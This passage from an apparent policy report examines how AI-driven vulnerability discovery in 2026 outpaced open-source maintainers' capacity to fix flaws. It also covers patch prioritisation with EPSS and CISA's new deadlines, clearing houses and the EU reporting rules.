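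They also depend most on the public filters being good enough for a developer to release its next model. Anthropic judged its filters good enough for Fable 5 in June. But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause keeps a stronger model away from criminals who would try to get around the filters, but it also makes defenders outside the verification programmes wait, including those whose only obstacle is that Anthropic cannot confirm who they are.

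## May to November 2026: flaws are found faster than maintainers can fix them

Wider access let more people find flaws but didn't give anyone more time to fix them. The companies in Project Glasswing could assign engineers to their own code, while open-source projects had to rely on their maintainers, many of them unpaid. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published running totals. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and maintainers had patched 629.

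### From candidate to patch

The totals appear on a public dashboard that Anthropic opened on 22 May. The table compares Anthropic's figures for that day with those Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November. Coopersmith (2026) copied the main May figures to a security mailing list on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
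|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates (possible flaws, before any human check) | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about 3 patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a patch therefore rose from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%. The number of reports that had received no reply also rose, from 145 in May to 1,452 in November.

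Findings also pile up before they reach maintainers. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for them. That left about 28,000 candidates that no firm had reviewed and no maintainer had seen. At 27 reviews a day, the firms would need almost three years to review them, even if the models found nothing new. The firms had also judged about 4,100 more findings valid than Anthropic had reported after their review. Some were already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms had too few people to report them.

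In May Anthropic had said that there were few patches partly because most of the 90-day disclosure period remained, and partly because maintainers had a heavy workload. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also thought it was undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fixed flaws without publishing an advisory and it had to look for those fixes itself.

By November, the 90-day period no longer explained much of the gap between reports and patches. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would have had no patch after at least 164 days. The true number is probably higher, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported later. But some of the 967 may have been false alarms or repeats, since outside firms had not checked most of the May reports. The rest must be due to missed patches and overloaded maintainers.

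### A backlog is not a count of harm

None of these figures measures how many people the flaws have hurt. A flaw hurts someone only if an attacker finds it, builds an exploit and reaches a system that runs the faulty code. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding counts as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not plan to fix it. A maintainer might reasonably leave a bug alone if attackers cannot normally reach that part of the code. The count of 629 patches does not measure how many users are protected, since many may not have installed them.

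A backlog gives attackers more time. VulnCheck warned in June that while Anthropic's findings waited, other researchers using AI would probably find many of the same flaws, and attackers might exploit some of them first. By September, other researchers had found at least some of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among the findings whose details Anthropic had published, maintainers had patched 18 before the company reported them. Attackers can also find the same flaws independently.

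### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed Anthropic's results since April and published the harshest account of them in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that Glasswing had found little of importance and had left maintainers to check its findings. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers distrust long lists of AI findings. But most of its figures come from Anthropic's own records, and others can check them.

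Those records include a ledger of 7,349 findings. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash, the same kind of fingerprint that Anthropic published in April for unpatched flaws. For most entries, outsiders can see little more than the hash, some dates, the status and the severity ratings, although VulnCheck describes all 7,349 as public. Anthropic reveals the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

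According to VulnCheck, the ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the other entries: 4,866 findings reported but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. The two records therefore nearly match on how many flaws Anthropic had reported but differ on how many maintainers had patched.

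The gap probably exists partly because the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic reveals its details, normally about 45 days after the patch. That wait cannot explain the whole gap, because the dashboard already counted 421 patches when Garrity checked it in early September, about 55 days before the November update. If the wait were the only delay, the ledger should have shown at least 421 fixes by that update. Anthropic may have kept some details private for longer than usual, or the ledger may have been out of date, since Anthropic updates it in large, infrequent batches. The company had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

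The ledger doesn't reliably show how fast flaws are being fixed. Between September and November, its count of fixes rose by 15, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. Even the higher figure is far below the number of reports.

VulnCheck also misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, as proof that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Under Anthropic's definitions, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the bug was already known, Anthropic withdraws the entry instead.

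This is still bad news for maintainers, because Anthropic had already sent them many of the duplicates. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers. By November, after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, it put the total at 3,225. Roughly a third of the unchecked reports may therefore have wasted maintainers' time. The average of 21 reports a day excludes these, so maintainers received more reports than it suggests.

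VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of the flaws. So little known exploitation counts against predictions that these flaws would cause a wave of break-ins. It is weaker evidence about whether finding them was worthwhile, because defenders found them first, and few attacks would have followed if they repaired the flaws in time. The count also leaves out the thousands of flaws that had no public record yet.

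### How many reports are worth reading

Anthropic's 94.2% figure for valid findings covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. Maintainers apply a stricter test, also considering whether an attacker could reach the flaw, whether it is new, and whether it violates one of the software's security guarantees.

The difference is clearest in the severity ratings. The outside firms agreed with Claude's rating for 88% of the 1,868 ledger findings they had assessed. But among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The two comparisons cover different sets of findings, so they do not prove that the firms were wrong. But a maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would probably treat many ordinary repairs as emergencies.

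The curl project found its reports even less useful. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 from Anthropic by early November. The project had published 34 of them, and decided that 19 of those did not describe vulnerabilities and 6 described low-severity ones. It had not yet judged the other 9. VulnCheck cited these results to question the 94.2% figure, but the two are not comparable, because VulnCheck describes the curl reports as coming from a new service that skips human review.

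Other maintainers had better results. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even when no person had reviewed them. Arapov particularly valued reports that included a working exploit, because an engineer could confirm them at once. Curl is unusually well audited, so its rejection rate may be higher than most projects'.

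### How much time maintainers have

A few people write most of the code in many important projects. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) reports the Census III study's finding that four or fewer developers made 80% of the changes in 64% of the most-used open-source projects. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026) reports that a Reddit user checked who made every change to 23 core projects and found that 11 relied on one or two people. The user chose this small sample, so it cannot show that half of all critical software is in this position. Census III is better evidence of how few people do the work, though some people who write little code may still review reports.

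Until early 2026, these maintainers complained mainly about the quality of AI-written reports. Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in January because so many worthless reports were coming in. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found that the most popular projects were affected most, and that maintainers of smaller ones feared they would be next. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a later Linux Foundation survey, which also found that low-quality AI submissions affected large projects most. Maintainers of these large projects named burnout as their main concern.

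In the spring the reports became more accurate, and there were many more of them. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by August the OpenSSL team was receiving about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

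An accurate report still takes time to read. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said it usually took 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before starting on a fix. If OpenSSL's messages took as long, its team would spend 35 to 70 hours a month reading them, up from 5 to 9. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, said AI scanners had made triage harder, according to CyberScoop. The tools tend to produce what users ask for, so someone who asks for flaws may get speculative ones that a person then has to investigate.

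### Checked reports with a proposed fix

In a pilot, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code, tried to do more of this work before a report reached the maintainer. The pilot covered six projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. It was named after Microsoft's tool Codename MDASH, which *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as teams of AI agents that look for flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them.

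Microsoft and GitHub reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before the maintainers received a private report.

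By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) by Taiwan's 商傳媒. The pilot's share of flaws fixed, about 56%, is far better than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard, but its share is only 14% if we count only released fixes. The other 41 fixes may have been waiting for each project's next release.

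All six projects had also received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so they may have had more time for repairs than most. The ImageMagick maintainer said that a checked report with a suggested fix made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer was more cautious, saying that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs still depended on the maintainers' limited time.

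This approach moves much of the labour from volunteers to paid staff, so it is limited by how many paid staff there are. The researchers spent about two days checking each project. At that pace, one team would need more than five years of working days to check the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard, and by then the first projects checked would have plenty of new code. Models can write the fixes more cheaply, but many of their patches were wrong in the study of DARPA's contest, and maintainers have to find the bad ones unless someone else checks the patches first.

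### Clearing houses

Another remedy, suggested by Torvalds's complaint, is a clearing house that combines different researchers' reports of the same flaw and sends the maintainer one. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a programme that was to run such a clearing house for open-source software and critical infrastructure companies. It was also meant to speed up repairs, with help from CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies.

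Industry announced at least five schemes of its own between May and July, including Athena, from the software security company Chainguard, and Akrites, from the Linux Foundation. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, said banks had used the latest AI models to find flaws that they were "not equipped to fix". Such a bank needs somebody who can write a patch and persuade the maintainer to accept it, and a list of merged reports does not provide that.

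Some of the schemes serve narrower groups. Project Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, aims to help Red Hat's business customers with the versions of open-source software they run. This can protect those customers even when a volunteer maintainer has no time to fix a flaw, but other users benefit only if the fixes also reach the original project.

A clearing house also works only if finders use it. If there are several, two researchers could send the same flaw to different ones, and the maintainer would still receive it twice. Each clearing house would also hold a collection of unpatched flaws that a thief or hostile state would want. CISA's warning that every additional party could leak a flaw applies here, though a maintainer who receives more reports than they can read may accept that risk.

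### Reports without human review

Anthropic took almost the opposite approach from GitHub's. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities for free and sends the results to maintainers without human review. Projects must apply and can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explained that the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models found.

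Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. This is a much better result than curl's, but the testers did not maintain those projects, and they saw only findings with the most serious ratings.

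Maintainers who join can tell the scanner what to test, how to rate severity and what sort of patch they would accept. Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline, which removes some of the pressure on maintainers. A 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms a finding through its usual process.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objected that this solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' only if they have the time. Anthropic partly agrees, and its *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. OpenSSL's team may well benefit, since it can confirm a good report quickly. Two volunteers who maintain an image library and already have a backlog of reports would do better to wait for verified ones, even though their code may contain more flaws.

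### Whether credits buy time

Money could help projects that cannot keep up, depending on what it pays for. Anthropic had already donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced a further $35 million fund. The fund gives credits for using Claude to organisations that help maintainers patch flaws, automate scanning and patching, or make software resistant to whole classes of attack. TNW (2026) wrote that the fund pointed "at the real bottleneck".

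Model credits only indirectly relieve the shortage of people to review patches. They pay for a model to sort reports, remove duplicates, draft a patch and write tests for it, but not for a volunteer to take a day off work and decide whether the patch is right. An organisation that already employs engineers can use credits to help each one handle more reports. A project short of reviewers would get more draft patches without gaining anyone to review them.

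Nearly nine-tenths of the support pays for computing, although people are in shorter supply. Divided evenly among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, the $4 million in cash comes to about $5,900 each and the $35 million in credits to about $51,000. The donations were never meant to be divided this way, and a few shared specialists would probably achieve more than 680 small payments. Many projects have no reliable income for upkeep, as Zorz (2026) noted in September in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, and AI coding tools were also giving their maintainers more ordinary code to review.

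### Removing whole classes of flaw

Maintainers could also reduce the number of flaws they have to fix by making certain kinds impossible, most obviously memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. About two-thirds of the CVE records listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November were for memory errors. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them, but rewriting an old library in a new language is a large job and can introduce new mistakes.

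Formal verification can leave the library in its original language. A formal proof shows that a program behaves correctly on every input within stated limits, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so maintainers do not have to trust the person or model that wrote it. Cost has long kept most projects from trying formal verification. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Models might do some of this work more cheaply, and Anthropic's fund, which supports attempts to resist whole classes of attack, could pay for projects to try.

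A proof that rules out memory errors would spare maintainers a lot of triage, because they could reject any scanner report of such an error in the proven code without an hour's reading. But a proof holds only within its stated limits, and a real product may give the library larger inputs or use it in ways that the proof does not cover. Someone who understands the software also has to confirm that the proof establishes the right property. When maintainers change the code, they or a model must update the proof, or it may no longer apply.

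Proofs about memory would also not address the other third of the listed flaws, which include faulty login checks and forged certificates. VulnCheck knew of two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited, and at least one of them, in the publishing program Ghost, was not a memory error.

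## Installing patches before attackers use the flaws

Users still have to install the patches that maintainers release, and in 2026 there were far more of them than before. By mid-November the public catalogue had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

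No organisation runs all the software in the catalogue, and one update often fixes several flaws. Attackers also use only a small share of the flaws. An organisation that cannot install every patch therefore needs to know how much time it has and which patches matter most.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Published estimates of when attackers start using a flaw range from 80 days after it becomes public to a week before its patch exists, mainly because researchers count different flaws and measure from different starting points.

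*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what faster patching can achieve. An organisation that installed every patch 31 days after the flaw was published would have been ahead of the first known attack for 304 of the 495 flaws, assuming each patch was ready by then. Installing each patch on the day of publication would have protected it against at most 75 more. Attackers were already using the other 116 by that day, or the flaws had no published record. Old flaws matter too, since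 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack.

Google's analysts estimated that the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation was minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier figures as 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024. A few flaws that attackers used for months before a patch can pull the mean below zero, so the estimate does not show that most exploited flaws were zero-days. The security firm Rapid7 instead measured how long flaws took to reach CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and reported a median of 5 days in 2025, down from 8.5.

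The date on which a flaw is listed as exploited can be much later than the first attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared public records of patches and exploitation, and found that the patch came first for 307 flaws and the exploitation for 59. But most of the exploitation dates were the days on which someone added the flaw to a catalogue. Among the 59, the patch came a median of about 7 days after a catalogue listing, but about 23 days after the attack in the five cases where someone had observed it first-hand. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that listing dates understate how long attackers could use a flaw before a patch was available.

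Faster discovery of flaws had not yet produced a matching rise in attacks soon after publication. Garrity counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws had been published. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, close to the rate for flaws in general. These counts end in June, before attacks rose that autumn.

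### How long organisations take

The largest measurement of patching comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which used more than a billion anonymised records of flaws on CISA's list, supplied by the security firm Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Analysts counted how many instances (roughly, one flaw on one machine) were still unpatched each week after CISA listed the flaw. In 2025, 35% were still unpatched after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed unpatched much longer.

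The median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at 9 days, and organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year. But the total number of instances had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

Verizon also reported a median of 43 days, which is longer than the 9-day figure because it measures the time to full resolution. An organisation that patches most of its computers in a week but doesn't fix the last forgotten server until week six has taken six weeks. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median organisation had just 16 listed flaws, up from 11, according to CISO Platform's summary of the report, so much of the difficulty must lie in reaching every affected machine.

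According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the incidents in Verizon's report happened between November 2024 and October 2025. Patching was therefore already falling behind before anyone outside Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview.

Verizon suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a maximum speed that depends on human checks and approvals. Abbasi, of Qualys, goes further, arguing that no additional staff or tools could close the gap and that organisations need software that repairs machines automatically. Qualys sells such software. The records show that past increases in effort did not keep up with the load, but they do not prove that larger increases could not. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the US think tank CSIS, also favours AI-assisted repair but says the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilots.

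### Choosing what to install first

Many organisations sort flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A high score means an attack could do great damage, but not that one is likely. In an example from Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision*, a flaw scored 9.8 that nobody exploits is less urgent than one scored 7.2 that attackers began using this morning. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days.

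Suppose attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws. An organisation whose software contains 2,000 of the flaws can expect attackers to exploit about 28 of those. Each patch fixes one flaw, and the organisation has time to install only 200. If it chooses them at random, it will fix about a tenth of the 28, or roughly three.

In March 2025, Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, compared the two scores with recorded attacks in *Introducing EPSS v4*. Patching every flaw with a severity of 7 or more meant patching 51% of all published flaws, and covered 75% of those that attackers used in the following month. Choosing flaws by EPSS covered about the same share with only 6% of the patches.

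| How the organisation chooses | Patches installed | Exploited flaws covered, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | About 3 |
| At random among flaws with a severity of 7 or more | 200 | About 4 |
| Highest EPSS scores first | 120 | About 21 |

Prioritising by severity helps so little here because about 1,000 of the 2,000 flaws count as severe, and the organisation can patch only a fifth of them. With EPSS, it would still have time for 80 more patches.

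The real advantage may be smaller. In its test, Empirical Security counted attacks on around 12,000 flaws a month, much more than 1.4% of the catalogue, and rarer targets may be harder to predict. The 1.4% is also only a rough estimate of the share of any one year's flaws that attackers will exploit. VulnCheck divided the number of newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, by the number of newly published ones, and attackers may take years to exploit some of the flaws published in 2026.

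EPSS works worst on new flaws. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies which found that scores were often low or missing when a flaw entered CISA's list. A fifth version came out in June 2026. It scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1 (Empirical Security, *EPSS V5 Is Here*). No general score can account for what a particular machine does. A hospital might sensibly patch the computer that controls its drug supply before a lobby display, even if the display's flaw has a higher score.

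### CISA's list and the new federal deadlines

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is simpler to use because it lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) explains that a flaw usually gets on the list only when there is credible evidence of exploitation. CISA started the list in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the flaws on it, but did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The deadlines were 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones.

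CISA's list is far from complete. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw them use 61 of the newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's list. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the same six months, while CISA listed 82. Both firms publish lists that compete with CISA's, but the gap is too wide for an organisation to assume that an unlisted flaw is safe.

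On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the old deadlines with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. An agency now asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. Is it on CISA's list? Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet? Could an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would a successful attack give total control of the machine? The table condenses the 16 combinations of answers that InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* sets out.

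| Answers of "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only "on CISA's list" | 14 days |
| Only "reachable from the internet" or only "can be automated" | 60 days |
| Only "total control", or none | The next major upgrade |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is on the list and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already used it. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE record, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are reachable from outside. That requires an accurate inventory, which many organisations do not have.

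Suppose the hospital in the image library example belonged to a federal agency. Its scan workstations are not on the public internet, but an attacker could automate the attack and take them over completely. The hospital would have 60 days to fix the flaw, or three days if CISA then added the flaw to its list. In the example, installing the manufacturer's update alone took 40 days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or some other remedy already exists.

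The directive also usually gives agencies more time to patch a machine if they take it off the public internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For a listed flaw that gives an attacker total control but is hard to exploit automatically, the deadline goes from three days to 14.

CISA expects the short deadline to be rare. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that he was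 "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of who is right. From the same day, companies that sell cloud services to the government must follow matching rules, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services.

### When an update does the damage

Organisations have good reason to hesitate before installing a patch. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its security software on customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

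The CrowdStrike file that crashed customers' computers contained new rules for detecting attacks, and customers could not postpone it as they could postpone new versions of CrowdStrike's software. An airline's computers would still have crashed even if it had carefully tested every ordinary patch. The case is therefore a stronger argument for suppliers to release updates gradually than for customers to delay patches by weeks. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a small share of machines first, it would probably have noticed the crashes before most customers received it.

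An organisation can do the same with ordinary patches. An office with 1,000 laptops might update 20 on the first morning and the rest the next day if nothing breaks, and still meet a three-day deadline. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends setting a target for how soon a critical patch should reach every affected machine, then measuring how long it takes. The organisation can then keep the checks that prevent failures and drop those that continue only out of habit. For example, a two-day test that has caught bad patches is worth keeping, but a committee that meets once a month to approve them probably isn't.

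The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. This seems right for most office computers, since a bad patch is usually easy to notice and reverse, while a break-in may go unnoticed and do permanent damage. The balance is different for a ventilator, where a bad patch could harm a patient.

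### Equipment that has to wait

Medical scanners, factory controllers and water pumps often run for decades, and the operator may need the manufacturer's approval before changing their software. Some will never get another patch. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reports that Britain's NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or protect them in other ways.

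NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends listing every system that can be reached from the internet, then disconnecting any that do not need to be reachable, especially old and industrial ones. It also advises organisations to assume that an attacker will get in somewhere. The hospital could put its scan workstations on a separate network that connects only to the scanners and the image archive. An intruder who broke into a receptionist's computer would then have no direct route to the workstations. But doctors on the wards still need the images, and each connection the hospital opens for them is a possible way in.

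Strong login checks and patches protect against different kinds of attack. Exploited flaws were the starting point for 32% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant division investigated in 2025 and 31% of the breaches in Verizon's report, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Many of the others began with logins that were stolen or obtained by trickery, as at Colonial Pipeline, and patches do little against those. Requiring a second proof of identity stops many of them, though Mandiant found criminals phoning help desks and persuading staff to let them bypass it. A second proof of identity also does nothing against a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login.

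Logs help an organisation notice an intruder and find out afterwards what the intruder did. Many companies delete theirs after 90 days. Kutscher reports that in some espionage cases the intruders had stayed for nearly 400 days, so the record of how they got in had already been deleted. Someone also has to read the alerts, because a minor one may be the only warning an organisation gets. Criminals who break in often pass the access to another group that does the damage, and the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

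Backups limit the harm when other defences fail, although they cannot undo the theft of patients' records. Ransomware gangs now try to destroy backups first, so Kutscher advises keeping them outside the organisation's normal login system, in storage that nobody can alter. The hospital should also practise restoring them, since it may otherwise discover during an attack that a backup is incomplete.

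### Clues that come before the patch

Coordinated disclosure relies on attackers learning little while maintainers prepare a fix. But open-source projects do much of their work in public, where anyone can read bug reports and proposed code changes. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that AI agents could turn these clues into working exploits, so keeping the formal announcement secret protects users less well than it did (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

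Information about flaws was leaking before these models existed. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that information about a flaw could become available as soon as the problem was first publicly reported. For more than half of the flaws, the exposure lasted over 30 days. Models reduce the effort needed to search thousands of projects for such hints.

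If Madhavapeddy is right, the 35 days the image library's maintainers spent on their patch were less safe than they seemed, unless the maintainers worked in private. The argument supports the shorter disclosure deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero announced in November. It also gives maintainers a reason to prepare a fix privately and release it the same day it becomes visible, which is hard for volunteers who already have a backlog.

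Sometimes maintainers fix a flaw in a project's main code, where development continues, but not in the version that people download. Copying a fix into a released version is called backporting. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for missing backports and told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that he had found thousands, including serious ones in well-known projects. He gave no full list, and Orca sells security software, so the total is hard to judge.

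Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting a fix to older versions is mostly manual, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some maintainers had built tools to automate backporting but forgot to use them.

A hospital supplier that always installs the newest release can therefore still be running software with a flaw whose fix is already public. It should check that the version it uses includes the fix, and ask the maintainers if it cannot tell. Maintainers could avoid the problem by treating a flaw as resolved only when every supported version includes the fix.

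### Reporting attacks in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities when attackers are using a flaw in their products. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gives makers 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report, with a final report due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties, including rules on designing secure products, start in December 2027.

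Open-source stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software for commercial use. They have lighter duties. They must keep a cybersecurity policy, report actively exploited flaws and cooperate with the authorities, but they face no penalties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Two volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time would not normally count as a steward.

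These reports could give authorities earlier and more reliable evidence of exploitation than today's catalogues, whose dates often show only when somebody updated the catalogue. If the authorities pass on a warning, the reports could also help other users protect themselves before a patch exists. But the authorities will hold details of unpatched flaws, with the same risk of leaks as a clearing house. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so the manufacturer of the hospital's workstations might not have to report under it.

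## Defenders with little money and few staff

Small hospitals, water utilities, schools and town halls have little staff time for sorting flaws by risk, updating machines in stages and practising a restore from backup. In 2026 AI developers offered such organisations a lot of access to their models. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that this may not be enough because many defenders of critical infrastructure lack the resources, expertise, incentives or trust in current systems to use AI for defence. Free access to a model provides only some of the resources, and none of the expertise, incentives or trust.

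### Why slow organisations become more exposed

In August 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argued that most organisations don't respond when attackers improve, although the debate about whether AI favours attack or defence usually assumes that they do. It called them trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly.

Until recently, many small organisations could spend almost nothing on security and escape attack. There were far more vulnerable organisations than skilled attackers had time for, many people with the right skills could earn a good living legally, and police sometimes traced and arrested those who turned to crime. A year without an attack then seemed to justify the same budget for the next.

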